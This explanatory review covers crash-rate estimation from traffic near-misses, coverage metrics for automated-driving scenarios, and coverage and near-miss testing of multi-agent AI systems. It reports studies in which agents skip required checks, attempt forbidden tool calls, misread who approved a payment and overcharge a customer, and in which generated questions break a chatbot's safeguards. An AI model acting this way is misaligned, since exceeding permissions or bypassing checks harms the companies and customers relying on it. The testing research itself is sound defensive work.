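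### From near-misses to a crash rate

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics for estimating how often events more extreme than any in the data occur. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses a common version of it, which in outline works as follows.

1. Take the lowest TTC in each encounter and reverse its sign, so that higher means more dangerous. A TTC of 1.5 s becomes −1.5, and a crash is 0.
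2. Choose a threshold u, say −1, and keep only the encounters above it.
3. Fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which they exceed the threshold. For a high enough threshold, it approximates the tails of many different distributions.
4. Extend the curve to 0 to find R, the probability that an encounter above the threshold is a crash:

R = (1 − ξu / σ)^(−1/ξ)

5. Multiply R by the number of such encounters in a year.

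Here σ describes the spread of the excesses, and ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. The result is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose an intersection has 1,000 encounters a year with a TTC below 1 s, and σ is 0.3. If ξ is −0.2, R is 0.0041 and we should expect about four crashes a year. If ξ is −0.1, we should expect 17. If ξ is −0.3, the curve reaches zero exactly at the point of collision, so we should expect none.

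Liu and colleagues applied the theory to five intersections with traffic lights in Leeds, UK. At each intersection, they simulated an hour of traffic five times with drivers that follow simple rules and five times with drivers controlled by a machine-learning model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. They then compared the predictions with police records from 2021 to 2023.

With the learned drivers, the researchers fitted a curve to each hour separately and averaged the results, and all five predictions fell within the 95% interval for the recorded crash rate. When they pooled the five hours before fitting, three of the five predictions fell within it. With the rule-based drivers, no predictions fell within the interval, and most of the fits were statistically invalid. The researchers had left the rules at their default settings, whereas earlier studies with better results had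 first adjusted the rules to local traffic.

Five out of five is weaker evidence than it appears. The intersections had only 17 recorded crashes between them, so the intervals are wide. For an intersection that averaged one crash a year, the interval runs from 0.21 to 2.92. Guessing 1.5 crashes a year for every intersection would also have scored five out of five. At one intersection, the two ways of fitting the same simulated conflicts predicted 1.79 and 0.01 crashes a year. At another, ξ ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across the five simulated hours, a wider range than in the example above. The published formula also scales R up by time but not by the number of encounters above the threshold, which makes the agreement in absolute numbers harder to interpret.

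Counting simulated crashes directly gave much worse predictions. At one intersection, the learned drivers crashed so often that the predicted rate was 47,304 crashes a year, compared with 2.67 in the records. This is partly because the simulation covered only five hours per intersection, so each simulated crash added 1,752 to the yearly prediction. But the learned drivers also crashed 27 times in those five hours, which is a failure of the driver model. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the scarcity of crashes in the training data.

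Other researchers are applying extreme value theory to near-misses that automated cars record with their own sensors. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study that estimated crash risk this way across six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Its measurements are far more detailed than counts of hard braking, but extrapolating from near-misses to crashes still depends on the shape of the distribution's tail.

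### Near-misses among AI agents

Researchers have tested several candidate measures of danger on agents doing benchmark tasks, but they have not yet published a comparison of any of these measures with losses in real deployments.

In the purchasing example, a late price increase from $8,000 to $10,400 puts the order above the purchasing agent's limit. Four steps normally follow the new quote: the purchasing agent updates the order record and sends a payment order, then the payment agent reads the record and transfers the money. The company could avoid a loss in two different runs. In the early catch, the purchasing agent asks a manager for approval as soon as the new quote arrives. In the late catch, the payment agent reads the record, notices that the price has changed since the approval, and stops.

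| Candidate measure | Early catch | Late catch |
|---|---|---|
| Steps left, including the transfer | 4 | 1 |
| Independent checks still to come | 1 | 0 |
| Loss at stake | $2,400, or $10,400 if the goods never arrive | The same |
| Agents that accepted the error | 0 | 1 |

A test that looks only at the final outcome would pass both runs.

The number of steps left is the closest counterpart to TTC. Just as TTC usually assumes constant speed, this count assumes the agents follow their usual workflow. But a step has no fixed duration. Four steps may take two seconds, which is too fast for a manager to intervene, or they may take until the next morning. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that there is often room to catch an error. In 95 failed runs, a median of five recorded steps passed between when the error entered and when it showed. Since all of these runs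 failed, they don't show whether errors with more steps left are less likely to cause harm.

Testers also need to know which actions are irreversible. For driving, *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) separates reversible losses, such as discomfort, from irreversible ones, such as injury or damaged property. For agents, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts 536 tools into five classes. It counts an action as fully restorable only if someone has saved the earlier state, the agent or its operator can restore it alone, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Editing the order record can meet these conditions, but paying supplier A cannot, because a refund depends on the supplier.

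Even this classification leaves room for dispute. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals. In a replay of 2,158 recorded agent runs, a rule based on the classes would have asked for approval before all 29 harmful actions that could be traced to an attack, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that distinguished only reading from writing. It would also have asked 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, about as often as the simpler rule. The researchers acknowledge that this does not establish a reduction in real harm. *POLAR* (2026) instead proposes a graded score, with zero for an irreversible action and an intermediate value for one whose effects someone can partly repair.

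Counting the remaining checks measures danger only if those checks work and do not all fail together, as two reviewers on the same model may. *EAIR* (2026) tracked errors through simulated company workflows. In one, later agents stopped 62.5% of the problem cases before they reached the customer, but 35 of the 60 interceptions happened when the sales agent decided whether to send. In another, 62.1% of runs bypassed the only reviewer that had been given the policy. An agent may also perform a check and disregard the result. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) describes one that looked up who had sent an approval, then treated the sender, a junior analyst, as the finance controller. Every check can also work while the whole process breaks the rules, which *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) identifies as a separate kind of failure. For instance, the purchasing agent could split the $10,400 into two orders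 of $5,200, each within its limit.

The most developed near-miss measure for agents, from *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026), identifies runs in which an agent skipped a required check but still got the right result. For example, an airline allows customers to cancel within 24 hours of booking, and an agent cancels a booking because the customer says it was made this morning. If that is true, the outcome is correct, even though the agent never looked up the date. The method turns the company's policy into code that lists what an agent must look up before each action that changes a record, then searches the trace for that lookup or an equivalent one. Among otherwise successful airline runs that changed a record, 8% to 17% contained a near-miss, depending on the model. *PolicyGuide* (2026) counts individual actions instead of runs, and reports 25.4% for a standard agent on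 airline tasks and 47.6% on retail tasks.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found that in 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score, the agent had broken at least one procedural rule, so a violation alone is a poor predictor of failure. One of the paper's graded scores predicts failure somewhat better. Given one failed and one successful run, it identifies the failed one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *From Features to Actions* (2026), agents lost track of the state of the task 2.7 times as often in failed airline runs as in successful ones. Both results link an agent's behavior during a benchmark task to failure at that same task, so they don't show that an agent with many near-misses today will cause more losses next month.

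The size of the loss is easier to measure, at least when the loss is financial. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists an agent that charged $2,010 to a simulated customer with a budget of $1,000. For other harms, *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) proposes a severity scale based on whether an action is reversible, whether it affects anyone besides the user, and whether it gives someone new access. These criteria do not include the size of the loss, so a developer would have to record it separately.

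Testers can also measure how many agents an error reaches. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in six multi-agent frameworks and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. The statement reached every agent in five of the six, including some with a dedicated reviewer. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) presents a model that predicts such spread from how each agent responds to errors on its own. But an error that spreads further isn't always more harmful. A wrong delivery date might reach every agent without doing harm, whereas the overpayment can happen when an error reaches only two.

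A company can also count harmful actions that its safeguards blocked. Yu (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, recorded attempted and completed violations separately and found large gaps between them. A low number of completed violations may therefore mean that safeguards are blocking an agent's repeated attempts.

To validate any of these measures, developers would have to record near-misses in several deployments and then compare the losses that follow. Losses may be rare. If one order in 10,000 goes wrong, a deployment needs 100,000 orders to produce about ten losses. Developers could run a first test with less effort on benchmarks such as *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), in which programs check both whether a coding agent finished its task and whether it caused unintended harm.

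## What does a coverage percentage for driving scenarios count?

Criticality metrics measure how dangerous each scenario was, but not whether the set includes the scenarios the car will meet. Developers usually report that as coverage, the percentage of items on a list that the scenario set contains. Each developer chooses the list, so two developers with the same recordings can report very different percentages.

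### Four metrics on one set of recordings

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp give the clearest definitions in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024). They want a metric that can reach 100% under practical conditions. Kilometers driven cannot reach 100% because there is no total to divide by, and neither can the number of concrete scenarios.

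They tried their four metrics on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways that contains more than 40,000 km of driving at six sites. They treated each of about 110,000 vehicles as the recording car and assumed it could see everything within 100 m. They then used software to find about 237,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as cut-ins, braking by the car ahead, and overtaking.

**Tag coverage** uses labels for features that matter in the operating domain, such as a truck nearby. It measures how close each tag comes to appearing n times in each category:

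tag coverage(n) = Σ min(n, N(L, C)) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C with tag L, and the sum runs over every pair of tag and category. The formula caps each count at n, so a surplus of common pairs can't make up for a shortage of rare ones. Here are four of the counts from highD:

| Tag | Recording car changes lane with a vehicle behind it in the next lane | Recording car merges between two vehicles |
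|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle changes lane to the left | 32 | 13 |
| Another vehicle changes lane to the right | 12 | 15 |

With n = 10, every cell reaches the cap, and coverage is 100%. With n = 20, the cells contribute 20, 13, 12 and 15, which is 60 out of 80, or 75%. With n = 100, they contribute 72 out of 400, or 18%.

The full table has 18 tags and 10 categories. All 180 cells contain at least ten scenarios, so coverage at n = 10 is 100%. At n = 100 it is 96.6%, because only nine cells fall short. In eight of those nine, the recording car changes lane while another vehicle is alongside or changing lane too. A tester would probably want plenty of examples of these situations, but the average doesn't show how few there are.

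**Time coverage** measures how much of the recording falls within scenarios. M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at moment t:

time coverage(n) = Σ min(n, M(t)) / (n × number of moments)

With n = 1, time coverage was about 75%. For the other quarter of the time, there was either no nearby vehicle or none doing anything on the list. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding one category, "no leading vehicle", would raise time coverage to 100%. That increase would come from changing the catalog while using the same recordings. Two very broad categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere", would also give 100% for any recording.

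**Actor coverage** is the share of relevant road users that play a main part in at least one scenario. If A is the set of relevant road users and B the set of those in scenarios, it is:

actor coverage = |A ∩ B| / |A|

The coverage percentage depends on which actors the developer decides are relevant. For vehicles ahead in the same lane and within 10 m, actor coverage was 100%. Extending the distance to 15 m lowered it, because in a traffic jam the second car ahead can be that close without belonging to any scenario category. Including the neighboring lanes reduced coverage substantially, and no category had a main role for a vehicle two lanes away.

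**Actor-over-time coverage** deals with vehicles that are close at one moment but take part in a scenario only later, when they are far away. For each relevant road user a, it takes the moments T_a at which that road user is relevant and calculates the share of them that fall in a scenario involving it. It then averages the shares:

actor-over-time coverage = (1 / |A|) Σ_a [ (1 / |T_a|) Σ_t min(1, K(a, t)) ]

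K(a, t) is the number of scenarios that involve actor a at time t. A truck that drives nearby for ten seconds and takes part in a scenario for four of those seconds contributes 40%. In highD, this metric was nearly the same as actor coverage for vehicles ahead in the same lane and generally a little lower for other vehicles.

Detection errors also affect time and actor coverage, which rise when software reports cut-ins that never happened and fall when it misses real ones. Adding a category for a rare event to the catalog can raise time coverage but lower coverage of the tag table, because it adds a row of nearly empty cells.

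### Coverage and completeness

The "no leading vehicle" example shows why a developer also needs to ask whether the catalog itself is adequate. Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, call a catalog complete if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. They treat coverage as a quantity and completeness as a yes-or-no judgment about whether the catalog is sufficiently complete for a given use.

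One proposal is to argue for completeness by dividing the claim into smaller ones and trying to refute each. For example, one smaller claim is that a list of basic scenarios, each involving the car and one other road user, captures every interaction of that kind. A moment in traffic that fits nothing on the list would refute it. A search of inD, a set of drone recordings with 13,499 trajectories at four urban intersections, found no such moment. Software identified 59,253 basic scenarios in the recordings, and every second belonged to at least one.

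One unclassified second would have proved the list incomplete. Glasmacher and colleagues found none, but this shows only that the list is adequate for the inD recordings, which they say are far from complete for any reasonable operating domain. They also assumed that the system under test responds only to how other road users move, which leaves out anything that might confuse its sensors.

Their rules have to define each category by what is present. A catch-all such as "not a vehicle" would include road users that nobody had thought of, and the gap would never show up. "No leading vehicle" has a similar weakness, because it applies to both an empty road and one with a fallen ladder in the lane.

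A complete catalog may also become incomplete, for example when a new type of vehicle appears, so Glasmacher and colleagues recommend reviewing it regularly. And the car may meet conditions outside the domain its developer designed it for. De Gelder and colleagues leave measuring that gap to future research.

### Estimating what nobody has recorded yet

New types of scenario can always turn up. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (2019), Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues therefore propose a metric for estimating how many types the tests have missed. In *Safety assessment of automated vehicles* (2019), De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues compare this task to the "unseen species problem", in which a biologist estimates the total number of species from the animals caught so far.

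The simplest estimates of what remains unseen use the number of types that have appeared only once or twice. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 events, in which 20 types occur exactly once and 10 exactly twice. The probability that the next event belongs to a new type is then about 20 / 10,000, or one in 500. A standard lower estimate for the number of unseen types is 20² / (2 × 10) = 20. If the fleet meets 50 events an hour, a new type should appear roughly every ten hours.

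These estimates assume that future traffic resembles the recorded traffic, and they depend on how finely the developer divides events into types. The developer also can't learn from them what the missing types are or how dangerous they might be.

A related method is to plot the number of types found against the amount of data. Glasmacher and colleagues found that this curve flattens for inD, as do the curves for individual parameters such as starting speed. A flat curve suggests that more recording at the same four intersections would add little, though recording at a fifth might make the curve rise again.

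A developer may know a type of event well but still have too few examples to know how its parameters vary. The 2019 paper addresses this for single maneuvers, using about 2,800 braking events from 60 hours of driving. It describes each event by its average deceleration, the drop in speed and the final speed. The researchers fitted a distribution to these numbers with kernel density estimation, as de Gelder and colleagues later did for cut-ins. They then estimated how far the fitted distribution is likely to be from the true one:

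expected error(n) = E[ ∫ (f(x) − f̂ₙ(x))² dx ]

Here f is the true distribution and f̂ₙ is the one fitted to n events. Nobody knows f, so the researchers approximate the error from f̂ₙ, n and the amount of smoothing. They call the result a measure of completeness, but by Glasmacher and colleagues' definitions it is closer to coverage, because it takes the list of maneuvers and parameters as given.

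The amount of data needed depends heavily on whether deceleration is assumed to be unrelated to the other two parameters. Under that assumption, about 800 events bring the error down to 0.003, but if all three may be related, the estimate is 28,000, ten times as many as the researchers had. They suggest an error threshold of around 0.001 for studying extreme cases. Extending their fitted curves that far gives roughly 50,000 events with the assumption and on the order of ten million without it. The observed correlation was fairly low, which supports the assumption for typical braking but is weaker evidence about the rare, extreme braking that matters most for safety.

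### Combinations and bins

A test suite can contain rain, night and motorcycles without containing a motorcycle on a rainy night. Combinatorial coverage measures such gaps. A test suite has full t-way coverage if, for any t factors, every combination of their values appears in at least one test. Wotawa (2022) describes combining this kind of testing with a formal model of the driving domain to find critical scenarios.

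Suppose we describe a cut-in by four factors with three values each. Testing everything would take 3⁴ = 81 tests, but nine are enough to include every pair:

| Test | Vehicle cutting in | Weather | Light | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car | Dry | Day | Short |
| 2 | Car | Rain | Dusk | Medium |
| 3 | Car | Fog | Night | Long |
| 4 | Truck | Dry | Dusk | Long |
| 5 | Truck | Rain | Night | Short |
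| 6 | Truck | Fog | Day | Medium |
| 7 | Motorcycle | Dry | Night | Medium |
| 8 | Motorcycle | Rain | Day | Long |
| 9 | Motorcycle | Fog | Dusk | Short |

These nine tests cover 100% of pairs, 33% of triples and 11% of complete combinations. They include a motorcycle at night, a motorcycle in rain, and rain at night, but no test combines all three. If the automated car fails only when all three coincide, these tests will miss the failure despite their 100% pairwise coverage.

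The gap in this table is a continuous distance that we have divided into three bins, and any such division is partly arbitrary. Suppose we divide gaps of 5 to 60 m into five equal bins. A single test at 15 m then fills the bin from 5 to 16 m. If the other car is 20 km/h slower, that test requires a deceleration of about 1 m/s², but a 5 m gap, which is in the same bin, would require three times as much. Narrower bins reduce this problem but also lower the percentage. Ten tests could fill all five bins, but at most ten of fifty narrower ones, or 20%.

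Arab and colleagues report 100% coverage of a space defined by speed, time to collision and road friction, using 1,880 simulations of emergency maneuvers at a T-junction. All three parameters are continuous, so the percentage must depend on how finely the researchers divided them. GUARD, a 2023 method that Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025) describe in *SCOUT*, avoids fixed bins. It uses a statistical model to estimate where in the parameter space a result crosses a chosen threshold, and divides the space there.

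### Classifying recorded drives

Some combinations of features are impossible, and counting them would make full coverage unreachable. For example, a car can't change lanes on a single-lane road. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2023) excludes many impossible combinations by arranging features in a tree, where "lane change" appears only under "multi-lane road". Each combination the tree permits is a class, and coverage is the fraction of these classes observed.

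The researchers simulated 100 five-minute drives in towns and analyzed each one from the viewpoint of every vehicle. This gave 1,104 hours of driving, which they cut into 113,767 segments. They measured coverage with the full tree and with parts of it.

| Features included | Classes observed |
|---|---|
| Roads, lanes and signs | 100% |
| Weather, time of day and traffic density | 97% |
| Pedestrians crossing, in different conditions | Over 90% |
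| Interactions with other road users | 72% |
| Roads and interactions together | 48% |
| All features | 26% |

All of these percentages describe the same recordings, so a coverage figure means little unless the developer also publishes the tree. Some classes also occur far more often than others. When roads and interactions are combined, 15 of the 175 observed classes contain three quarters of the segments.

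With the full tree, 3,702 classes never occurred, too many for anyone to examine individually. Schallau and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found only five. One was a yield sign with heavy traffic. The three simulated maps had just one junction with a yield sign, on a small side road, so a developer could fill this gap by adding a map. For another pair, overtaking and a red light, the developer would first have to decide whether the combination matters.

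Schallau and colleagues had perfect information from the simulator, but in real recordings a person or a model has to recognize the features. Yildiz and colleagues developed SCOUT to do this quickly for 68 types of conflict between road users, such as a car turning across another's path. They first trained a larger model to label scenes from a fleet of automated cars using images, then trained SCOUT to reproduce those labels from data the car's own software had already computed. SCOUT takes 7.3 seconds on average, compared with 69.4 seconds for the larger model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person.

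SCOUT scored 0.80 on F1, and the larger model scored 0.84. F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that are reported. An automated tool designed by experts produced most of the reference labels, so these scores partly measure agreement with that tool.

Even small error rates can matter for rare conflicts. Suppose a type of conflict never occurs in 90,000 scenes, but the software wrongly reports it in one scene out of 1,000. The developer would see 90 examples and count the type as covered. Someone needs to check the reported examples of rare types by hand, which is feasible because there are few of them. SCOUT also has no threshold for how many examples of each type are enough.

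### Counting only valid tests in generated worlds

Some newer simulators generate tests with a world model, a neural network that creates the car's surroundings as it drives and lets other road users react to it. A tester might request a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and get ordinary daytime traffic. The simulator may also produce a crash caused only by a simulation error.

*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between what the tester requested, what happened, and what counts as valid evidence. Suppose a tester requests 20 combinations of conditions and 15 occur. If the only examples for six of those 15 are simulation errors or repeats of failures already counted, the tester has valid evidence for nine combinations.

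realized coverage = requested combinations that occurred / all requested = 15 / 20 = 75%

valid coverage = requested combinations with valid evidence / all requested = 9 / 20 = 45%

Cui and colleagues made 360 requests to DriveArena, a simulator of this kind. Of these, 304 ran in full and 56 only in part. With one driving program under test, 72 of 90 longer runs completed, and with another, only 58 did. Testers therefore can't assume that coverage with one driving program applies to the next, even if they make identical requests.

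In a separate test, the researchers examined 1,219 dangerous-looking events from a traffic simulator and classified 690 as simulation errors. They then compared methods for choosing 100 events. Choosing for coverage alone scored 24% for coverage, but 58 of the events were invalid and only 17 were valid failures of the driving system. WM-Cov's rule scored nearly the same, 23%, with 99 valid failures and no invalid events. The comparison favors WM-Cov because its rule penalizes the kind of invalid event that the researchers counted against each method.

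The labels are also uncertain. In a check of 141 events, labels matched exactly for only 41%. Most disagreements were about which failures were duplicates, and none were about which events were simulation errors.

Cui and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop testing. The tester stops once recent runs add little valid coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the estimated failure probability has a narrow enough uncertainty range. Simulation errors must also be rare, and all required combinations must be covered. On a constructed set of runs, a version of this rule stopped after 66. The tester chooses all of the thresholds, so the rule makes the decision to stop explicit but doesn't show that the evidence is sufficient. Estimating a failure rate would also require exposure data.

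### How companies decide

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners who develop or test automated driving systems at nine companies in six countries. The researchers recruited seven of them through existing contacts, so the interviews can't show how common each practice is in the industry.

The practitioners described several ways of deciding whether to move to the next stage. Some compare results with requirements they set before testing. Others use coverage and performance figures, or release the system in stages with a mileage target for each. Two said they rely partly on engineering experience when the boundary is unclear, and two said time and resources also affect how much they test.

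They also described ways to increase coverage, such as adding scenarios from road data or generating new ones with AI, but none reported an established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient.

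## How has coverage been measured in systems of several AI agents?

Developers of AI agents have no widely accepted standard for how much testing is enough, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). They mostly decide project by project, for example by sampling some recorded runs or choosing an acceptable failure rate. Ordinary software has established measures, such as the share of code lines that tests execute. But a test suite can execute every line without showing how an agent chooses a tool or decides which other agent should take over. Researchers have therefore started to count other things, including permissions, handovers and the orders in which agents act.

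### Turning a workflow into obligations

*Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (Kahani and Bagherzadeh, 2026) counts the parts declared in a workflow's code. Its main example is an airline's customer-service system, which OpenAI publishes as sample code. A triage agent receives each request and passes it on. An FAQ agent answers questions with a lookup tool, and a seat-booking agent changes seats with an update tool. Both can hand the conversation back to the triage agent.

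The method works as follows.

1. Software reads the code and builds a graph of the agents and tools. The connections show which tools each agent may use, which it may not use, and which agents can hand over to which others.
2. The software leaves out any agent that no chain of handovers can reach.
3. Every remaining agent and connection becomes an obligation, meaning something that at least one test has to exercise.
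4. For each obligation, a language model writes a customer message that should trigger it, without naming the agent or tool.
5. The software sends the message to the agents, with stand-ins for the real tools, and looks for the expected event in the trace. If the event is missing, the language model sees what happened and tries again, up to five attempts in total.

The customer-service system has 13 obligations:

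| Kind of obligation | In the example | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Reach an agent | Triage, FAQ, seat booking | 3 |
| Use an allowed tool | FAQ agent looks up an answer; seat-booking agent changes a seat | 2 |
| Test a restriction | Triage agent with either tool; FAQ agent with the seat tool; seat-booking agent with the lookup tool | 4 |
| Hand over | Triage agent to each of the other two, and each of them back | 4 |

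Kahani and Bagherzadeh calculate coverage separately for each kind of obligation.

A test may need several attempts to trigger a handover. In another workflow, a general assistant is supposed to pass Spanish speakers to a Spanish-language assistant. The first three test messages asked for help in Spanish, and the general assistant answered them itself. It handed over only when the fourth message asked it to reply in Spanish "or connect me with someone who can." The obligation then counted as covered, even though a typical customer's wording might not trigger the handover.

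Kahani and Bagherzadeh applied the method to ten workflows with 403 obligations, using GPT-4.1 mini both to write the messages and to run the agents. The tests triggered 45 of 65 allowed tool uses (69%) and 31 of 41 handovers (76%). The abstract gives 54 of 75 and 36 of 48, but only the totals of 65 and 41 fit the overall count of 403.

In four workflows, every tool was at most one handover away from the agent that receives the request, and the tests triggered all seven allowed uses. One investment workflow accounted for 11 of the 20 misses. Many of these were handovers that the software had wrongly listed as tools and could not call, so no message could have triggered them and full coverage was unreachable.

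### When does a test exercise a restriction?

Suppose a company runs 100 tests, and the FAQ agent, which isn't allowed to change seats, never changes one. If all 100 customers asked about baggage, the company has learned nothing about the restriction, because the agent had no reason to use the seat tool. Kahani and Bagherzadeh therefore count a restriction as covered only when the trace contains explicit evidence, such as a refusal or a blocked attempt.

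The experiment recorded only attempts to use forbidden tools. For each of the 248 restrictions, the language model wrote messages that might tempt the agent to use the forbidden tool, and a stand-in for that tool recorded any call and returned a refusal. Agents attempted the forbidden call for 23 restrictions (9.3%), in six of the ten workflows. In a research workflow, for example, a user asked for sources immediately, and the coordinating agent called the source-gathering tool itself instead of handing the task to the search agent.

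We can't conclude that the other 225 restrictions held under pressure. In the customer-service example, requests to change a seat tended to go straight to the seat-booking agent, so they put no pressure on the FAQ agent to break its restrictions. The paper reports no violations of this workflow's four restrictions, but the triage agent did attempt a forbidden lookup during a test of the seat-booking agent. The reported count excludes this attempt because it covers only attempts by the agent each test targeted.

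The overall rate of 9.3% also depends heavily on one workflow. In all ten workflows, every pairing of an agent with a tool is either allowed or restricted, so the number of restrictions grows quickly with the size of the workflow. The largest, with 12 agents and 12 tools, contains 132 of the 248 restrictions. Its agents attempted 4.5% of their restricted uses, compared with 15% in the other nine workflows combined. Kahani and Bagherzadeh ran each evaluation only once, so these rates could change on a second run.

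### Counting the orders in which agents act

Coverage of individual connections leaves out the order of events, but *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes it. One of its examples is ShortsMaker, an application that makes short videos using four agents: a script writer, a voice actor, a graphic designer and a director. There is one valid path through the work if the application fixes the speaking order, and two if the agents can choose, because the voice actor and graphic designer can then go in either order.

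FLARE uses a language model to read an application's code and list its valid paths and each agent's expected behaviors. It then measures the share of paths and of behaviors that occur in testing. The list of behaviors also includes three kinds of fault: empty replies, unproductive loops and drifting off the task, so an application has to malfunction to reach 100% behavior coverage. Average behavior coverage was about 91%, or 100% when the faults were excluded.

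FLARE also uses coverage to choose the next test, a technique called coverage-guided fuzzing. It picks an earlier setup and changes an agent's model, the randomness of its replies or, where the rules allow, the starting order of the agents. If the run adds a new path or behavior, FLARE becomes more likely to choose that setup and that kind of change again; otherwise, it becomes less likely to. The user's request stays the same, because a different request would change what counts as a correct result. Finally, one language-model agent searches the logs for failures and another checks its findings.

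Hui and colleagues tested FLARE on 16 open-source applications of 80 to 550 lines of code. FLARE covered 96.9% of paths on average, while the best of three existing fuzzers covered 87.4%. These averages are coarse because an application with one valid path can only score 0% or 100%. Behavior coverage was nearly the same for FLARE and the best alternative.

FLARE found 56 failures in the agents' behavior and 5 crashes. The other fuzzers found between 2 and 6 crashes and no behavioral failures, but they couldn't judge behavior. The comparison therefore doesn't show that pursuing coverage helped FLARE find the 56 behavioral failures. Hui and colleagues could have tested this by having FLARE's two judging agents examine the other fuzzers' logs.

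Most of the 56 failures did not depend on the order of events. Agents did a task wrongly in 25 cases, as when one analyzed property listings in Milan instead of Rome, and 16 cases involved tools. Agents violated the speaking order in 4 cases, and the system failed to stop at the right time in the other 11. In ShortsMaker, for example, the settings did not let an agent speak twice in a row, so the director could make the video but could not then end the job.

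When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 3 Pro inside FLARE, path coverage fell to 90.6% and behavior coverage to 81.6%, but behavioral failures rose to 67. FLARE uses the language model to list the paths and behaviors, determine which of them occurred, and judge the failures. The two versions' percentages therefore have different denominators, so a lower percentage does not necessarily mean weaker testing.

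### Testing a particular moment

Random changes might take a long time to produce a specific event, such as a supplier raising its price just after the purchasing agent approves an order. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) describe a more direct method that they use at BMW and Amazon Web Services. They replace the language model's replies with scripted ones until the conversation reaches the point they want to test, then switch to the real model.

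In one test of a driver-assistance agent, scripted replies take the conversation through a greeting and a check of the car. The real model then responds to a request for winter tires. Software checks the trace, not the wording of the reply, to see whether the agent booked the right appointment. Another test checks that an agent for diagnosing cloud failures looks at the system's architecture before it reads the error logs. The purchasing company could similarly script an approval and a higher quote, then see what the real purchasing agent does.

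Kohl and colleagues report 96% coverage for the driver-assistance agent, measured over 136 statements of code and their branches. This figure does not measure how many of the possible conversations they tested. Their evidence for the method's benefits is developers' observations, without a comparison to other kinds of testing.

Developers can also check a rule against a whole trace. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) calls such rules contracts and suggests using coverage of them to guide the choice of tests. One example in the paper requires a verification step shortly before any action that affects the outside world. For the purchasing company, a contract might forbid a payment order after a revised quote unless someone has approved the new price. Checking this contract can reveal a dangerous sequence only if a test produces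 it. Paduraru and colleagues have not yet reported any experiments.

### How the combinations multiply

Suppose that a group contains ten agents and that each has one of four dispositions: cooperative, careless, self-interested or hostile. The number of possible groups is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

At one minute per run, testing them all would take two years. The number of pairs is much smaller. There are 45 ways to choose two agents and 16 ways to assign their dispositions:

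45 × 4² = 720

Every run includes all ten agents, so it exercises 45 of these pairs. Covering all 720 pairs takes at least 16 runs, and a few dozen are enough.

Some failures need three agents. The overpayment in the purchasing example happens only if the supplier's agent, the purchasing agent and the payment agent all contribute to it. A group of ten agents has 120 × 4³ = 7,680 triples, and each run exercises 120 of them. Thirty runs can cover every pair but fewer than half of the triples. Covering all the triples would take at least 64 runs, which is still feasible, but some failures need four or more agents.

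Pairs can also hide a dangerous order of messages. Consider two tests of the purchasing agent:

| Test | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval | Payment | Revised quote |
| 2 | Revised quote | Approval | Payment |

If payment always follows approval, these tests cover every possible order of any two events. For example, the revised quote comes after the approval in test 1 and before the payment in test 2. But it never comes between them, which is the order that causes the overpayment.

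Conversations multiply even faster. Wang, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *NEO*, describe a system at eBay that simulates users to test a single chatbot for sellers. Each simulated question has an intent and a tone, and it either follows up on an earlier question or starts a new topic. With n questions, I intents and T tones, the number of possible conversations is

N = n! × (I × T)ⁿ

The factor n! counts the ways to connect the questions. The second question can follow the first or start a new topic, the third has three options, and so on. With the four intents and 21 tones that Wang and colleagues describe, five questions allow about 500 billion conversations. Neo therefore samples conversations, using probabilities that the tester can adjust.

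### Does higher coverage find more faults?

An experiment with Neo illustrates how covering every type of attack equally can waste tests. Neo wrote 120 questions designed to break the chatbot's safeguards, 24 for each of five types of attack. Six people wrote another 120 between them, choosing the types freely. The people succeeded seven times and Neo four times. All 11 successes came from questions that combined several kinds of attack, of which the people had written 33 and Neo 24. Their success rates on these questions were similar (21% and 17%), so the people did better mainly because they wrote more of them. However, Neo took half an hour and the people took about five hours.

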